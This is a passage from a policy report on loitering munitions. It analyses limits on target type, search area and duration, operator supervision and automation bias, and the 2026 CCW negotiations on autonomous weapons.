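The objection applies less well to loitering munitions, which can usually circle and look again. Jamming is a more serious obstacle, since an enemy can cut off supervision however much time the munition has left. Boulanin and colleagues similarly say that users should assume the enemy may break the link, and should therefore restrict the target type and build in a fail-safe. The military disadvantage is that some munitions will ditch without hitting anything, and some lawful targets will escape.

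### Which targets the weapon may look for

A limit on target type specifies what the munition may attack without further approval. Tanks and munitions raise less concern than vehicles that civilians also drive, and Boulanin and colleagues consider people the most problematic target. A person's legal status can change while their appearance stays the same, so someone who matched the target profile before the change would still match it afterward.

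What the weapon strikes depends more on what matches its target profile than on how such a limit is worded. Article 36 describes sensor-fused weapons, such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, which search a small area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. An order might restrict such a weapon to armoured vehicles, but tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, and the weapon could mistake one for a target. The order prevents this only if the sensors can tell these vehicles from armoured ones, or if none of them are in the search area.

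Engineers can narrow the profile by combining several signs, such as heat, weight, shape and speed. This usually lowers the false alarm rate but, like a higher threshold, makes the munition miss more lawful targets. Engineers can also program a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. The list helps with fixed sites, but it will not include a cellar where families took shelter the night before.

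### Why area and time matter

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of civilians whom the software has a chance to mistake for targets. Suppose a munition searches for fighters without an operator's approval, and its false alarm rate is 2%. It then has a 98% chance of correctly passing over any one civilian. If the errors are independent, it has a 0.98 × 0.98 chance of correctly passing over two, and so on. For *n* civilians:

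**chance of at least one wrong nomination = 1 − 0.98ⁿ**

The result is 18% when the munition scans 10 civilians and 64% when it scans 50. Earlier, the same formula gave the risk to one civilian over ten passes. Here the munition scans each person only once, so repeated passes would raise these figures.

Doubling a munition's search radius quadruples the area it searches. If civilians are evenly spread, a munition that would have detected 10 of them now detects 40, and the chance that it wrongly nominates at least one as a target rises from 18% to 55%.

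Time has a similar effect because people move. The next table assumes that 10 civilians are in the area when the munition arrives and another 20 enter every hour. The table's 15 minutes and six hours are the shortest and longest flight times among the anti-personnel munitions that Bode and Watts examined.

| Time spent searching | Civilians seen | Chance of at least one wrong nomination |
|---|---|---|
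| On arrival | 10 | 18% |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 26% |
| 2 hours | 50 | 64% |
| 6 hours | 130 | 93% |

A commander who checked the area just before launch would have seen only 10 of the 130 people whom a six-hour search would expose to the software. Article 36 likewise argues that a commander can be expected to know what else is at risk, and to apply the law to it, if the area is small and fixed and the time is short. That knowledge becomes outdated as the search goes on.

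A loitering munition can strike only once, so finding the right target early ends the danger. Suppose the munition comes across one lawful target at a random point among the 50 civilians, and the software would detect that target 95% of the time. The chance that the first nomination is a civilian then falls from 64% to about 38%. The risk is greatest when the intended target has left, because the munition keeps searching and everyone it comes across is someone it should not attack. This is a strong reason to base the time limit on how long the target is likely to stay rather than how long the munition can fly.

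The errors may not be independent. If the software mistakes shovels for rifles, it may wrongly nominate a whole group of farm workers one day and nobody the next. The same average number of wrong nominations would then be concentrated in fewer flights. Any one flight would be less likely to include a wrong nomination than the formula suggests, but a flight that did could put many more people at risk. A short trial with no wrong nominations would also be weaker evidence that the munition was safe.

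Better software reduces the risk only if the army doesn't use the improvement to search more widely. With a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the chance of a wrong nomination among 50 civilians falls from 64% to about 10%. If the army then lets the munition search an area with 500 civilians, the chance rises back to 63%. Article 36 warned in 2013 that claims of greater sophistication could lead to weapons operating on their own over wider areas and for longer.

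Both limits need a rule for what the munition does when it reaches them. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a fail-safe that makes a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area if it leaves its boundaries, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. For a munition with a live warhead, the plan also has to cover where it comes down.

### How many munitions and strikes

A limit that works for one munition may fail if the commander launches many. Five munitions that each see 10 different civilians expose 50 people to the software. The chance of at least one wrong nomination is then again 64%, although each crew could truthfully report a risk of only 18%. Someone has to set a limit for the whole operation, particularly if the munitions are cheap.

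The munitions probably also share their software, so sending five does not provide five independent identifications of a target. If one misidentifies an object, the others could make the same error, and several might dive at the same van.

Each strike also changes the situation for the next. After the first explosion, neighbours may run to help the wounded, and a second munition may arrive when the target profile and proportionality assessment were both made before they came. If the commander has limited the operation to one strike, someone has to look at the scene again before ordering another.

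Staffing can also limit the number of munitions launched. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which a safe crew has one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people. Few armies would accept this for an expendable weapon, and a formula based partly on unarmed robots may not suit munitions. Still, it suggests that one operator for ten munitions is far fewer people than some specialists consider safe.

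### Keeping civilians out of the area

If no civilians are present, *n* is zero and the formula gives no risk to them, however poor the software. Their absence is therefore the most effective limit where armed forces can ensure it. Armed forces can declare and enforce exclusion zones at sea and in the air. On land, they can put up barriers and warning signs, as they do around some minefields.

Most loitering munitions search enemy-held ground, where the attacker can neither build a fence nor check who has stayed. Boulanin and colleagues ask how predictable, observable and controllable the surroundings are. An enemy-held town is hard to predict, observe or control, and if jamming has cut the video link, the attacker cannot observe it at all.

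Civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection. The people who declared the "red zone" around Kherson ignored this. An exclusion zone protects civilians only if the attacker uses it to keep them away and continues to check for them. Boulanin and colleagues add that controls on the environment where a weapon is used do not release anyone from the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

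Bode and Watts want states to forbid the use of loitering munitions as autonomous weapons in populated areas. The ICRC (2022) suggests allowing autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. This is stricter, because a road between two villages may be unpopulated and still carry a bus every hour. Bode and Watts's rule is easier to apply, since a commander can tell a town from a field on a map, but protecting the bus would then depend on the limits on target and time.

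### The ICRC's proposals of August 2026

The ICRC makes two of the strongest proposals in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also asks them to restrict all other autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. An earlier draft by the expert group included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

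The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. They might hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The ICRC adds that armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons, and that police might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

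For objects, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time. The bus can be a lawful target while it carries them, but it may go back to carrying civilians before the munition strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The restriction therefore addresses the problem of information from before launch going out of date during a long search.

The table applies the proposals to some of the weapons and uses described so far. The results are interpretations of the ICRC's wording.

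| Use | Under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| A Harpy attacks an air-defence radar without approval | Allowed, subject to other limits |
| A munition searches for fighters and attacks without approval | Prohibited |
| A munition searches for civilian lorries that may carry ammunition | Not allowed, because such lorries are not military by nature |
| Software chooses a propane tank at a petrol station | Not allowed, for the same reason |
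| An operator marks a person, the link fails and the munition follows that person | Probably not covered, because a human chose the target |

Restricting loitering munitions to military objects would still leave civilians at risk. If a Harpy attacked a radar antenna, a family sheltering beside it would be in the same danger as before, because the rule limits only what may be targeted. The rule would also do little for the driver of a tractor that the software mistakes for a tank. Narrow target profiles and limits on area and time are still necessary.

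The ban on targeting people would remove the most direct way for software to discriminate between them. A munition that may not search for people would not mistake men, members of one ethnic group or people on crutches for fighters more often than others. Discrimination could still arise in other ways, for example from the choice of search area or from software that overlooks some bystanders more often than others.

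#### What armies would lose

Soldiers on foot are among the most common targets in a land war, and the ban would forbid a munition from searching for them once jamming has cut its link. The case for an exception is strongest over a trench line that civilians left long ago, where the risk to them under the formula is zero. The British doctrine note of 2011 described a degree of autonomous operation as "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around. But wounded and surrendering soldiers are likely to be in a trench line too, and the experts SIPRI consulted doubted that software could reliably recognise surrender. Front lines also move, so a munition approved for use over a trench may be over a village a week later.

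The restriction on objects also has a drawback, because many lawful targets are not military by nature. An army may move its ammunition in ordinary lorries and put its command post in a school. Under the ICRC's proposal, the other side could still attack these targets, but a person would have to choose them. This puts the attacker at a real disadvantage only when no link to the munition works, and armies can reduce that disadvantage by using links that are harder to jam.

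Another objection is that rules should depend on what a weapon can do, not what it is aimed at. If software someday made fewer mistakes than soldiers do when targeting people, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This possibility deserves weight, but no published tests of a fielded munition support it yet, so the ban seems justified on present evidence. The restriction to objects that are military by nature is also well founded, though it is a greater disadvantage for an army that cannot keep its communication links open and whose enemy uses civilian vehicles.

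### A ban on machine learning in targeting

Bode and Watts recommend several limits similar to the ICRC's, and they go further on software. They want states to prohibit machine learning "and other forms of unpredictable AI algorithms" in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because such software could make decisions about targets harder to predict and explain, and make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

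The wolf and husky example illustrates their concern. The program relied on the snow, although nobody had designed it to, and its results gave no sign of this. With a munition, the first sign of such an error might be a strike on a civilian. By contrast, a reviewer can read a frequency table like the Harpy's. Boulanin and colleagues share the concern about machine learning, but respond with more training for users and stricter limits on use.

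A rule that a reviewer can read may still be a bad one. Software that looks for a warm engine is easy to explain, but it will predictably confuse a school bus with an armoured vehicle. A trained classifier might tell them apart far more often. In a hypothetical case where the ban led an army to switch from software with a false alarm rate of 0.2% to a simpler program with a rate of 2%, the chance of at least one wrong nomination among 50 civilians would rise from about 10% to 64%. The army might instead rely on an operator, as Bode and Watts would prefer, but the ban alone would not ensure that choice, and it would not affect the original Harpy.

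The phrase "targeting functions" would also need a definition. It could cover software that selects a target without an operator, software that only draws a box around a possible target for an operator to check, and the tracker that keeps a munition on a target someone has already chosen. A ban on the first would prevent machine learning from choosing targets, but extending the ban to the tracker might make a munition more likely to drift from a launcher to a lorry behind it.

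A rule about how a weapon performs, rather than which technique it uses, could address much of the same concern. According to the ICRC, the expert group's draft of July 2026 required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Under such a rule, an army could use a trained classifier if it could show how the software behaves in the places where crews will use it. But the army would usually judge its own evidence in secret, whereas a ban on a technique gives inspectors something definite to look for. Until outsiders can check such tests, the case for a ban is strongest for munitions that choose targets without an operator, and much weaker for software that helps an operator see.

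## Control during the attack: time, information, approval and abort

When the link works and a person must approve each strike, the operator may catch a mistake that the limits set before launch did not prevent. To do so, the operator needs enough time, information good enough to show when the software is wrong, the authority to refuse, and an abort function that works. An operator who lacks any of these can still approve the strike, but the approval adds little protection.

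### What fits into 30 seconds

Suppose a munition is 900 metres from a man its software has labelled a fighter, and flies straight at him at 30 metres per second. It reaches him in 30 seconds, but the operator cannot spend all of that time looking at him. The table breaks down this time for two speeds. All the figures except the flight times are invented.

| | At 30 m/s | At 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|
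| Flight time over 900 metres | 30 s | 15 s |
| Video reaches the operator | 1 s | 1 s |
| Operator turns from another task and takes in the scene | 8 s | 8 s |
| Abort command reaches the munition | 1 s | 1 s |
| Munition turns far enough away to spare the people below | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time left to check the target | 15 s | 0 s |

Doubling the speed halves the flight time and leaves the operator no time to check. Even at the lower speed, the operator has time to do little more than look. If asking an intelligence officer whether farmers work in that field takes 40 seconds, the answer will come after the strike.

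A loitering munition can spare the operator most of this pressure by circling until the operator answers. The 30 seconds then begin after approval, and the operator can use them to watch for a change, such as a child running towards the man.

If the operator does not answer, a munition that needs approval to strike keeps circling and may lose its target, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead with the strike. A distracted operator is therefore much more dangerous to civilians under a veto.

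Reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved targets within seconds are disputed. They concern lists of people recommended by software, not loitering munitions, so they do not show how long a munition's operator has to decide.

### A picture, a refusal and an abort

The operator who approved the strike on the farmer saw a box and the word "fighter". The operator needed to see the shovel to reject that label. A sharper image would have helped, and so would a wider view of the field, where other people may have been digging too.

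Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* draws on a distinction between sensors that use algorithms to infer which objects are present and sensors that extend the operator's own senses. A map with a red symbol for each suspected fighter displays only inferences, so an operator who sees nothing else cannot discover that a symbol marks a farmer. Live video gives the operator some evidence not already interpreted by the software. But if the software and the operator depend on the same blurred image, both may mistake the farmer's shovel for a rifle.

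Operators need the **authority to refuse** a strike in practice as well as in their written orders. A tired operator has a reason to approve a strike if approval takes one click and refusal requires a call to headquarters. Crews also have a reason to approve strikes if commanders judge them by the number of targets they destroy. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the power to hold fire, but their units had taught them to trust the system.

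An **abort** works only if the operator is watching, the link holds and the munition has somewhere safe to go. With the delays in the table, an abort cannot save a child who appears less than seven seconds before impact, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 30 metres per second, the munition travels its last 210 metres in that time. A promise of control "up to the last moment" is therefore incomplete unless the manufacturer specifies when that moment comes. An army could measure this in trials and show operators how much time they have left to abort.

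### How many munitions can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers use a ratio called *fan-out* to estimate how many vehicles one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how much effort a person must put into dealing with it. If that effort is measured as interaction time, the formula is:

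**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

Suppose each munition searches for 120 seconds between nominations, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each nomination. The fan-out is (120 + 30) / 30, or five. While the operator checks one munition's nomination, the other four can continue to search.

This works only if the nominations arrive one after another. If all five arrive together, the operator reaches the last one after 120 seconds. Munitions that need approval can circle while they wait. But if they strike unless the operator vetoes them within 30 seconds, four of the five strikes will go ahead without a check.

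Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct the formula by adding waiting time:

**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If five nominations always arrive together, the average wait is 60 seconds and the corrected fan-out is only 2.3, so five munitions are too many. With three, the average wait is 30 seconds and the corrected fan-out is exactly three. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each munition in the example takes up 20% of the operator's time, so three keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four 80%. Three therefore seems a more sensible limit than five.

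Waiting also includes the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured this in a simulation in which each of 12 participants supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the participants were active-duty officers or in officer training. The researchers gave each person one of four displays:

- a table of times and planned actions
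- a graphical timeline
- a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant had 30 seconds to veto

On average, participants took 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem once they had selected the drone. Drones waited another 35 seconds when participants were busy with other drones, and 263.7 seconds when participants had not noticed the problem. Once the researchers included these delays, the predicted number of drones that one person could control fell by 36% for the automatic display with the veto and by up to 67% for the other displays.

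Participants whose display made recommendations struggled most. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, which suggests that extra on-screen help can be distracting.

The experiment suggests that a simple fan-out calculation can be far too optimistic, but it had only three people per display, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The unnoticed problems included drones that circled because someone had forgotten to fire and drones that flew into dangerous areas, so the 263.7 seconds do not measure how long an operator would take to notice that a supposed fighter was a farmer.

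The formula has another weakness when applied to weapons, because the fan-out rises as operators spend less time on each nomination. Cutting that time from 30 seconds to four raises the fan-out from five to 31, but the formula doesn't account for whether four seconds is enough to see a shovel. An army should therefore find out how long operators need to reject most wrong nominations before it calculates how many munitions each can supervise.

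False alarms also reduce the number of munitions one operator can supervise. If a lower threshold makes each munition nominate someone after 60 seconds of searching instead of 120, the original formula gives three munitions instead of five. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember. An operator returning to the third munition must recall which street it was searching and whether the people there had already been checked.

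One operator can supervise many more robots in other tasks. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, cites field studies for the US military research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. A supervisor can tell a group of robots which building to explore and leave much of the navigation to them, but an operator who has to check whether each person nominated as a target is a fighter cannot combine the decisions in the same way.

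### Five levels of shared control

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that any single rule on human control for all weapons will be too strict for some or too permissive for others. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. They slightly modify Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control, which Bode and Watts also adapted, and propose where each level should apply.

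| Level | Division of work | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as part of the default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere, as part of the default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By international agreement, for targets that people identified during planning, or in places such as deserts or the high seas where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
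| 4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person can override or abort | By international agreement, for defending occupied sites or vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Nowhere |

The choice of the level of human control depends on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. The mission includes whether the weapon defends or attacks, and whether it targets people or objects. The main concerns about the place are whether civilians are there and how quickly conditions can change. As for the task, Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering, machine learning and swarming as strong reasons for more human control, because they can make a weapon less predictable.

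They argue that human control has to stop a malfunction before it leads to an unlawful attack, ensure that someone can be held responsible, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. They reject a Dutch proposal that commanders can exercise enough control when they plan an attack. A plan that is sound at launch may be out of date by the time the munition finds a target.

Manufacturers typically use "human in the loop" to mean that software nominates a target and an operator approves it. This arrangement is level 3, so under these rules an army could use it over a town only for targets that people had identified during planning, and only if states had agreed to this exception. The rules would prohibit the Harpy's autonomous mode, which is level 5, even against radars.

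The rule seems right to treat a search over a town differently from a ship's defence against missiles. Its ranking of level 2 above level 3 is less convincing, because the two can be almost the same. If the software lists two people and both are farmers, choosing between them is no safer than approving one. Level 2 helps only if the operator can reject the whole list.

The levels also depend on who performs each task, not how well they do it. An operator at level 3 with two minutes and clear video may have more control than one at level 1 who must pick a target from a few seconds of grainy footage. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by requiring displays that people can understand and training. A workable rule should also specify a minimum time for each decision and a maximum number of munitions per operator.

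### What the screen should show

Several changes to the screen might help operators reject wrong nominations. Researchers have tested a few of them in military tasks, though apparently not with crews operating real loitering munitions.

**Showing uncertainty** is common in civilian decision aids. A munition's software could display its confidence score alongside the word "fighter". But the same score can be far less reliable over a town than over a trench line. It would be more useful to show the operator how often similar identifications had been correct in similar places, if the army had tested this.

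The military evidence for this remedy is indirect. The West Point cadets relied more on an AI that researchers described as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate. A misleading figure on the screen could therefore sway operators as much as a correct one. General warnings seem weaker, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone strikes often followed a robot that had warned them it could make mistakes.

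For defensive systems that must react within a split second, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. Colours would be quicker to read than a number, but the operator would still depend on the software's estimate of resemblance.

**The operator could judge first**, before seeing the software's answer. The screen would highlight a person without a label, and the operator would answer "fighter", "civilian" or "cannot tell". If the software's answer differed, the munition would keep circling. Some breast-screening software similarly shows its marks only after a radiologist has examined the image.

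In both the aircraft-identification experiments and the simulated drone strikes, participants gave an answer before they got the machine's advice. Many in the drone-strike task then abandoned correct answers, so judging first does not prevent automation bias. Judging first may still reduce the bias, but neither experiment had a comparison group that got the advice first. It is likely to work better if the operator's first answer can block a strike than if the operator can change that answer after getting the advice.

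The military evidence on **explanations** is more direct but mixed. Explanations made Israeli military personnel less averse to an AI's advice, while people watching search-and-rescue drones tended to believe even false explanations. Neither finding shows that explanations help operators reject wrong target nominations while accepting correct ones.

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it essential that operators can understand the information the weapon processes and learn why it proposes an action. In their view, weapons that do not allow this are incompatible with meaningful human control. They acknowledged in 2019 that deep neural networks, which are now common in image recognition, mostly could not meet these conditions.

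An explanation is probably most useful if it shows the operator what to check. "Long object in right hand" directs attention to the shovel, whereas "matches fighter profile" only rephrases the label. Even the better explanation takes time to read and could distract the operator from a child at the edge of the picture.

Screen layout matters too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, especially for systems that will be upgraded. If red means "confirmed" in one version of the software and "uncertain" in the next, an experienced operator may be more likely than a new one to misread it.

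### Second reviewers, planted errors and logs

A **second reviewer** can catch many of the first reviewer's errors if the two judge independently. In the earlier example, an operator who rejected 80% of 19.6 wrong nominations still approved 3.9 of them. A second person who independently rejected 80% of those would leave 0.8. But 3.1 would remain if the second person rejected only 20% because they saw that a colleague had already approved each target.

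Two operators should review each proposed attack, just as two radiologists read each mammogram in many screening programmes. Radiologists work from still images and can usually take their time, but munition operators may not have that time. If each needs 30 seconds and they work one after the other, they take 60 seconds, twice the flight time of a munition 900 metres away. They should therefore work at the same time, without seeing each other's answers, and the munition should attack only if both approve.

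The military experiments on automation bias tested individuals, so they do not show how well a second reviewer would work in a crew. In some of the experiments, people followed advice from human analysts at least as readily as advice from AI, which is a reason for caution. Two reviewers may also each rely on the other to be careful. If both share a prejudice about the people they are watching, the second reviewer would do little to correct it.

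**Planted errors** let operators see failures that are rare in good software. A crew that reviews 20 nominations a day over the trench line would see a wrong one about every six days. In training, instructors could make one nomination in ten wrong, so the crew would see about two a day. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays, and pilots practise equipment failures in simulators.

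The method also measures how well each operator detects mistakes. Ten planted errors are too few for this, because an operator who normally catches 75% would catch all ten by luck about 6% of the time. Instructors would also need to include many correct nominations, since an operator could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

Planted errors belong in training, with recorded video or simulated targets. In combat, a deliberately wrong nomination could kill the person it marked if the operator approved it and the safeguard against firing failed. Even in training, planted errors may make operators too suspicious, since people can quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Those operators may then reject correct nominations. There seems to be no published test of planted errors with loitering-munition crews, but the method deserves priority because an army can see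 from the results whether it is working.

Logging can help the army find bad routines and change them before the next strike, but it cannot save anyone from the strike in progress. For each nomination, the log should record what the operator saw, how long the operator took, and what the operator decided. If operators approve nearly everything within four seconds, their commander has a reason to investigate. If the army later learns who the nominated people were, it could also check whether operators approve mistaken nominations of civilians more often for one group than for another.

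Aviation has long used flight recorders to investigate accidents, but crash investigators usually know that an accident has occurred. An army may never learn that a man it recorded as a fighter was a farmer. Response times are also easy to misinterpret, because an operator may look away for 15 seconds before approving a strike or take only two seconds to reject an obvious mistake. Requiring every review to last at least 15 seconds would not ensure that the operator paid attention.

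### The operator and the software as one system

Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that when people and AI systems make decisions together, agency, the ability to make choices and act, is distributed between them. It arises from their interaction, so examining the operator or the software alone cannot fully explain the decision. Most of the remedies above treat the operator as separate from the machine and responsible for checking its work, a separation Bode considers misleading.

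In the case of the farmer, the operator made the final choice, but others had already narrowed it. The software determined which of many people appeared on the screen as a possible target, and its label suggested what the operator should see. Developers had chosen the training images, someone had set the threshold, and a commander had set the pace.

Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave people more room to make their own decisions to those in which the machine's output largely determines what happens. The same munition's position on this spectrum could change as the operator's workload changes. An operator who supervises one munition in the morning may have time to question the targets it nominates, but may have to rely on the software after receiving four more munitions in the afternoon.

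Bode argues that giving a task to a machine also changes the work that remains for people, and can create new weaknesses. Software that searches for hours without tiring may leave the operator watching for rare mistakes, a job people do badly. She therefore criticises the common military idea that planners can list what humans and machines each do best and divide the work accordingly. The British Ministry of Defence used this principle in a 2018 paper on human-machine teams.

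An army needs to test the crew and the software together under realistic conditions, and repeat the test after a major update, because separate tests may not predict how the two perform together. Engineers might find that the software wrongly nominates 2% of civilians as targets, and psychologists might find that operators reject 80% of wrong nominations. If operators approve the other 20%, then 0.4% of civilians would be wrongly approved as targets. But operators may reject less than 80% when the software improves, when they supervise more munitions or when the screen changes.

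Bode recommends that armed forces map how people and AI systems interact in each task, decide where a larger role for the machine is acceptable, and write guidelines on that basis. She thinks a larger role may be less problematic in processing data than in nominating targets. But the two can be hard to separate, because a program that sorts video for an analyst also influences which people the analyst considers as targets.

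Bode's argument supports action well before the final approval. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government launched, similarly calls for legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stages of development. Bode was one of the commission's expert advisers, so the report is not fully independent support for her argument.

Distributed agency also makes responsibility harder to assign. Bode uses the term *moral crumple zone*, coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, for a person who is blamed for a decision they had little control over. An operator who gets four seconds and a poor picture could easily become one. But if agency belongs to a network of people and machines, each person in it might try to blame the rest of the network.

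Bode does not draw that conclusion, and she maintains that people must be able to exercise their own judgement. The law also still places its duties on people and states. Her idea is most useful for finding out which earlier decisions limited the operator's choice. If a commander gave one person ten munitions to supervise and 30 seconds to veto each strike, investigators should examine that order as closely as the operator's failure to notice the shovel.

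## What states have agreed and where they disagree

No treaty sets a minimum time for checking a target or a maximum number of munitions per operator. The closest thing to common rules on autonomous weapons is a text that the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026. It is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

### From the December draft to the September text

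In its draft of 18 December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, prevent the software from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon or that it can disable itself. The group also called for measures against unintended bias and automation bias.

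Delegates were still changing the text on the last evening of the talks. Accounts of the result from the chair, Human Rights Watch and Turkey, which spoke shortly before the adoption, agree on the main points but leave some details uncertain.

| Provision | What happened to it by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Kept, perhaps without "context-appropriate" |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Measures for exercising control kept; unclear whether all four limits survived |
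| No significant change to the mission without a person | Apparently kept |
| Use only against military objects | Removed by July |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed on 3 September |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| References to design and development | Removed |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Kept, with "must" instead of "should" |
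| Measures against unintended bias | Probably kept |
| Measures against automation bias | Probably kept, but the evidence is thinner |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Added after December, then removed |

The evidence on the draft's bias safeguards is indirect. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed their retention in the revised draft, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch does not mention bias in its list of later cuts. Neither source mentions automation bias separately.

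The four terms in the last row were in the July draft but not the December one, and the ICRC asked states to keep them. Some delegations objected that some of the draft's terms were not agreed terms of IHL, and the chair tried to keep the wording by adding explanations. According to another United Nations transcript, he described a requirement after the adoption that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. On this point, the adopted text is therefore weaker than the July draft but close to the December draft.

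Losing "traceability" may matter most for investigating strikes. A traceability requirement would have given outsiders a reason to ask for a munition's log of target nominations and approvals, but an army can claim to understand its weapon without keeping one.

The removal of references to design and development is a clearer step back from December, because many of the differences in error rates between groups arise at those stages. The measures against bias may partly compensate, but the group had already weakened them. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the drafters replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate". This left the December draft without an explicit call to look for bias, which a state can hardly mitigate without first finding it.

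The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the draft. Armenia wanted states to address the risk of buyers diverting the weapons to others.

Accounts of the text's legal scope differ slightly. Human Rights Watch says states narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. The chair referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could also include human rights law. The distinction would matter if, for example, soldiers used a munition to control a riot during an occupation.

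### Which loitering munitions the text covers

The September version of the definition replaces the December wording "can" with "is capable of" when describing what a system does. It also adds an exclusion for cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Delegates argued about how far this exclusion should reach. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway said a weapon would fall outside the characterisation if it was sent after one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or after "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Norway thought the weapon would still fall within the characterisation if the operator named three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield.

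Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels (United Nations transcript of 31 August). If a munition reaches Norway's convoy after two hours, for example, some of the tanks may have left and a bus may have joined behind the rest. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack.

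Israel replied that the essential question was who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon strikes it. China warned that a condition about timing would cover many older weapons that are not autonomous, since the operator of a passively triggered weapon cannot know in advance when it will go off. Singapore added that nobody can determine the exact circumstances of an attack, because the weather and the enemy may change them. It suggested that people take into account the *anticipated* circumstances.

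These objections are reasonable when applied to the exact moment of impact, but less persuasive against a time limit. A commander may not know whether a munition will strike after six minutes or nine, but can still require it to stop searching after ten.

Bangladesh preferred the wording "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, took it to mean a group that people have identified, not a category within which the system chooses targets.

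The next table applies the chair's explanation to loitering munitions. The results are interpretations, since no court or expert body has ruled on them.

| Munition | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A Harpy attacks any radar that matches its list of frequencies | Yes, because the crew has set only a category |
| A munition loses its link and searches a road for any rocket launcher | Yes, for the same reason |
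| A munition follows one launcher that an operator has marked | Probably not, because a person determined the target |
| Software nominates a man, but the munition cannot strike without approval | No, because it cannot complete the attack alone |
| The same munition also has a mode that needs no approval | Probably yes, even if the crew never uses that mode |

A munition with an approving operator is therefore outside the characterisation only if it cannot strike without that approval.

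The new exclusion makes the last row less certain. A crew might use a munition that has both modes to attack one particular launcher, then claim that it had determined the specific target. The chair said that capability decides the matter, but also that delegates should read the paragraph's two sentences together. It is also unclear whether an operator who approves a box on a screen within four seconds has "determined" a target. If that approval counted, a state could exclude an autonomous munition from the text's scope by adding an approval button.

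Under this boundary, a munition that always waits for an operator's decision is not an autonomous weapon, so the text's measures against automation bias do not apply to it. The operator who approved the strike on the farmer may have been using this kind of munition. If so, existing IHL would still govern the strike, but the new text would add no further rules.

Delegates also disagreed about the word "lethal". Israel and Greece wanted the characterisation to mention lethal force, while Belgium feared that this would exclude weapons that do not inherently kill. The dispute makes little practical difference for loitering munitions, because they carry explosive warheads. The December draft made clear that using a weapon only to destroy objects does not exclude it from the characterisation.

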